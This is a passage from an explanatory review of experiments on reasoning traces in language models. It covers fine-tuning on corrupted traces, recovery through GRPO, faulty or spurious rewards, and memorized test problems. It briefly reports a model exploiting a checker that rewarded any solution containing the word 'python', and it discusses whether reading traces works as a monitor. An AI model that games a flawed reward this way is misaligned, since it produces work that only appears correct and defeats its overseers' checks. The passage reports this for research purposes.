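The newer evidence favors traces with the right content. On iGSM problems longer than those in training, models trained on clean traces reached 58 to 83% accuracy, while models trained on swapped traces did no better than models trained without traces. Correct traces also gave the best results on most mazes when used to fine-tune Qwen3-8B. Kambhampati co-wrote the maze, question-answering and iGSM papers as well as the position paper, but the iGSM paper draws a narrower conclusion than the position paper. Puduppully and colleagues explicitly reject the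 reading that traces don't matter, and say that an invalid trace doesn't show that the model did no useful reasoning internally.

*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a position in between. In this view, a trace stores the state the model needs to continue its computation from one token to the next, but it doesn't have to mean what its English words mean. The scrambled iGSM traces fit this description well, since the model could use values from a block that no reader could follow. Swapped traces don't fit it, because they store nothing about the problem.

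These findings also matter to people who read traces to judge a model. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a study by their own group in which people trusted an answer more when shown a trace or its summary, whether or not the answer was right. Puduppully and colleagues warn that traces that are reliable on familiar problems may not stay reliable on harder ones, even when the model has no incentive to hide anything. At op 23, in just over half of the invalid traces with correct answers, a reader could find an error only by comparing the trace with the problem.

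They still think that monitoring traces can be useful, though they didn't measure how well a monitor would work. Kambhampati and colleagues would rather have people verify the solution itself. A program can easily check a maze solution by following the path, but people have no such check for many questions, so they turn to the trace.

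## Reinforcement learning after training on corrupted traces

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which might repair the damage from bad traces. In November 2026, Misra and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with OLMo-2-1B. They fine-tuned copies of the model on corrupted traces, then trained each copy using GRPO, with rewards based on the correct answers.

The six types of error come from 601 wrong solutions by an earlier version of the model, and 93.5% of those solutions fitted at least one type. The table shows each type applied to one of GSM8K's own solutions. The problem is to find the number of students in a class where two thirds have brown eyes, half of those students have black hair, and 6 students have both.

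| Error | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 × 2 = 12. 12 × 3 / 2 = 18. | 18 |
| Miscalculation | 6 × 2 = 10.41722. 10.41722 × 3 / 2 = 15.626. | 15.626 |
| Invented number | 8 × 2 = 16. 16 × 3 / 2 = 24. | 24 |
| Wrong operation | 6 × 2 = 12. 12 × 3 × 2 = 72. | 72 |
| Misplaced number | 6 × 2 = 12. 2 × 3 / 2 = 3. | 3 |
| Added operation | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72. 72 × 3 / 2 = 108. | 108 |
| Missing operation | 6 × 2 = 12. 12 × 3 = 36. | 36 |

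Some of the inserted errors look unnatural because the program draws the size of a miscalculation from a distribution fitted to the model's real mistakes and doesn't check that the result makes sense as a number of students.

Misra and colleagues gave each corrupted training set one of six types of error, placed in either the first or the last calculation, in 10% to 100% of the traces. Each of these sets also paired wrong steps with a wrong answer, wrong steps with the correct answer, or correct steps with a wrong answer. With one error-free set, this made 6 × 2 × 3 × 10 + 1 = 361 training sets.

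### Before and after GRPO

The main measure is pass@2, the share of problems for which at least one of two sampled solutions has the right answer. It tends to give higher scores than ordinary accuracy. For example, a model that solves a problem in 40% of attempts would solve it at least once in two attempts 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²).

Before GRPO, pass@2 was 43.61% after training on error-free traces and averaged 13.80% when every trace was corrupted. After GRPO, it was about 60% at every level of corruption, and every average was within 0.5 points of the error-free result. The worst single copy before GRPO was 43.57 points below the error-free one and solved almost no problems. After GRPO, the worst was 1.83 points below.

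Before GRPO, training on traces with correct steps and a wrong answer did the most harm, and training on traces with wrong steps and the correct answer did the least. This is partly because the test scores only the final answer. A model trained on correct steps with a wrong answer may still reason correctly and then state a different number. This would also help explain how GRPO could recover a model that scored almost zero, even though a group of samples that are all wrong provides no training signal. The model would need only a few correct samples to relearn to state the answer it had worked out.

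Errors in the first calculation did more harm than errors in the last, probably because they spoil more of the trace. Invented numbers did less harm than the other types of error. This may be partly because the program picks them at random between 1 and 1,000, whereas it always swaps multiplication with division and addition with subtraction. Krestnikov also found that consistent errors were worse than random ones. But randomness can't be the full explanation, because the miscalculations are random too and did more harm.

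Accuracy before GRPO didn't predict accuracy afterwards. The correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.00, depending on how many attempts the model had. This is limited evidence, because the results after GRPO were nearly identical and the small differences between them may have been mostly chance.

Misra and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning "unlearns" corrupted reasoning, but they scored only final answers. The reasoning probably did improve, since a right answer on GSM8K usually requires mostly sound steps. But they didn't check this, and in the maze experiments GRPO raised accuracy even when every trace stayed invalid.

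### Eight wrong sums

Misra and colleagues then removed nearly all the reasoning from the fine-tuning data. Their "form-only" traces have three lines: a question such as "What is 655 + 115?", a sentence giving the sum, and the answer. The corrupted version gives a random number, here 26, as the sum. They fine-tuned models on 8 to 256 of these traces and then trained them with GRPO on the ordinary GSM8K problems.

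| Fine-tuning data | Pass@2 after GRPO (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00 |
| Error-free GSM8K traces | 60.71 |
| 8 correct sums | 60.93 |
| 8 wrong sums | 69.30 |
| Correct sums, best result for any number of traces | 69.82 |

Training on eight wrong sums was thus better preparation than training on thousands of correct solutions. It also beat training on eight correct sums by 8 points, but that gap is probably due to an unlucky run with the correct sums. Their result was the only one from form-only traces that did not beat all 361 GSM8K training sets, and correct and wrong sums gave similar results at the other training-set sizes.

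Misra and colleagues explain their results by proposing that fine-tuning teaches the form of a solution and reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning. They suggest that long training on GSM8K solutions ties the model to one way of solving problems, which leaves GRPO less room to explore others. They therefore think developers could spend less effort removing faulty steps from fine-tuning data, as long as the format is intact and the later rewards are correct.

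The two kinds of fine-tuning differ in amount as well as content. With the reported settings, the model gets 8 updates from eight traces and about 6,900 from the GSM8K traces. Fine-tuning on eight ordinary GSM8K solutions would show whether the detailed reasoning or the extra training held the model back, but Misra and colleagues didn't try this.

Formatting also partly explains the low score without fine-tuning. The grader accepts an answer only if it follows an exact pattern, and the model trained with GRPO alone wrote poorly formatted solutions, so some of its correct answers may have gone unrecognized. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 80.1% of the problems, and the other models scored less than 10 points higher. Fine-tuning therefore mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

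### Skill from earlier training

OLMo 2 had already been trained on a lot of school mathematics before these experiments. Misra and colleagues chose it partly because its developers had tested for leaked test data. But the developers' report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), lists GSM8K's training problems and billions of tokens of synthetic mathematics in the mid-training data. The training on corrupted traces was therefore brief compared with the model's earlier training in mathematics, and GRPO then trained it on the same problems with correct rewards.

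The format of the traces may not be enough when a model lacks useful habits. In Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues' Countdown experiments, empty traces didn't help Llama, and they made Qwen stop developing the habits that had helped it. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the number of backtracks in the fine-tuning data also affected results after reinforcement learning.

Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, tested a harder task, answering questions by searching the web. They identified four useful habits: checking information against several sources, judging how reliable a source is, changing the search strategy and recovering from mistakes. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on different selections of traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash and then applied GRPO. The table gives the average score on three benchmarks.

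| Fine-tuning traces | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 13.9 |
| Random selection | 12.5 | 18.4 |
| Correct answers | 12.6 | 20.0 |
| All four habits | 11.8 | 22.3 |
| All four habits, correct answers | 11.3 | 23.6 |
| All four habits, wrong answers | 9.3 | 23.5 |

As on GSM8K, wrong answers in the fine-tuning data made almost no difference after GRPO, and the score before GRPO poorly predicted the final score. But the content of the traces mattered, because the selections led to different results even though they all used the same format. The model without fine-tuning learned the format within 20 steps of reinforcement learning and still ended with the lowest score. As in Countdown, though, a trace with a wrong answer may still have correct steps.

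### Errors in the reward

All these experiments rewarded correct answers. When Jin and colleagues added a bonus for each habit that appeared in a trace, the model used the habits much more often but performed worse than when it was rewarded only for correct answers.

Random errors in the reward are less harmful. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty rewards. If a checker accepts wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and rejects right ones with probability ρ⁻, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

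$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

Reversing the reward for 40% of questions gives *J* = 0.2, which should slow learning but not stop it. In one experiment with this many reversed rewards, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when rewards were reversed for only 30% of questions, which the formula doesn't predict.

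Errors that a model can learn to exploit are far more harmful. In another experiment, a checker wrongly rewarded solutions containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a correct checker. The corrupted traces gave Misra and colleagues' models no such incentive, because the reward in the second stage didn't depend on the traces.

At *J* = 0, the reward carries no information about which answers are right, so the model should learn nothing useful. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found an exception in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% accuracy on MATH-500, with five different rewards.

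| What the reward favored | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all solutions, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The same wrong and random rewards did little for OLMo 2 and Llama models, and sometimes harmed them.

### Why Qwen improved

Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, and the others at most 35%. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%. Shao and colleagues also made the original model begin each solution with a sentence saying it would use Python. This alone raised its accuracy to 64.4%, but the same sentence lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 36.8% to 8.2%.

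Shao and colleagues explain that random rewards could strengthen this habit because of clipping, which stops GRPO from changing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 stops at 0.6, but a token with probability 0.85 never reaches its limit, because 0.85 × 1.2 is more than 1. Random rewards raise and lower probabilities equally often, but clipping restricts increases more for less likely tokens, so the model increasingly favors what it already tends to write. When they removed clipping, the consistent gain disappeared, and some runs improved or worsened by chance.

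*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model could do this on a newer benchmark. When trained on freshly generated arithmetic, Qwen improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that training with wrong rewards activated memorized answers in Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo 2.

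Memorization can't explain every case. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found gains from random rewards in Llama models too. They calculate that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal, and argue that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also links the gains to how well a model can already do the task, even if it has never seen the test problems.

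### The same model at different ages

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OLMo-2-7B, a larger relative of the model that Misra and colleagues used. They trained checkpoints from different stages of its development on newly generated word problems in the style of GSM8K. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining solved 2.5% of the problems before this training. Correct rewards raised this by 79.5 percentage points on average, and random rewards raised it by 4.3.

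Soon after mid-training began, the model solved 13.5% of the problems, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average. The gain came from four of the eight runs, which reached 59% to 77.5%. Random rewards gave average gains above 10 points at only three of the twelve mid-training checkpoints and lowered accuracy at some others.

To test whether better sampled answers explained the difference, Mao and colleagues trained both copies on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The mid-trained copy still gained more: 4.5 points versus 0.6 with one set of answers, and 13.7 versus 2.9 with the other. So something about the model itself must matter too, not just the quality of the answers it samples.

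The model may have partly learned format. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and put the answer on a marked line. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The model couldn't have learned any mathematics from meaningless questions, so Mao and colleagues suggest it may only have become better at producing answers it could already work out.

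Reinforcement learning with correct rewards also needs some existing skill to build on. It raised OLMo-2-7B's accuracy by only 0.4 points when applied very early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens. Misra and colleagues started from a model that was much further along in training, so their results don't show that GRPO could repair the damage from corrupted traces if those traces were the model's main source of knowledge about a task.
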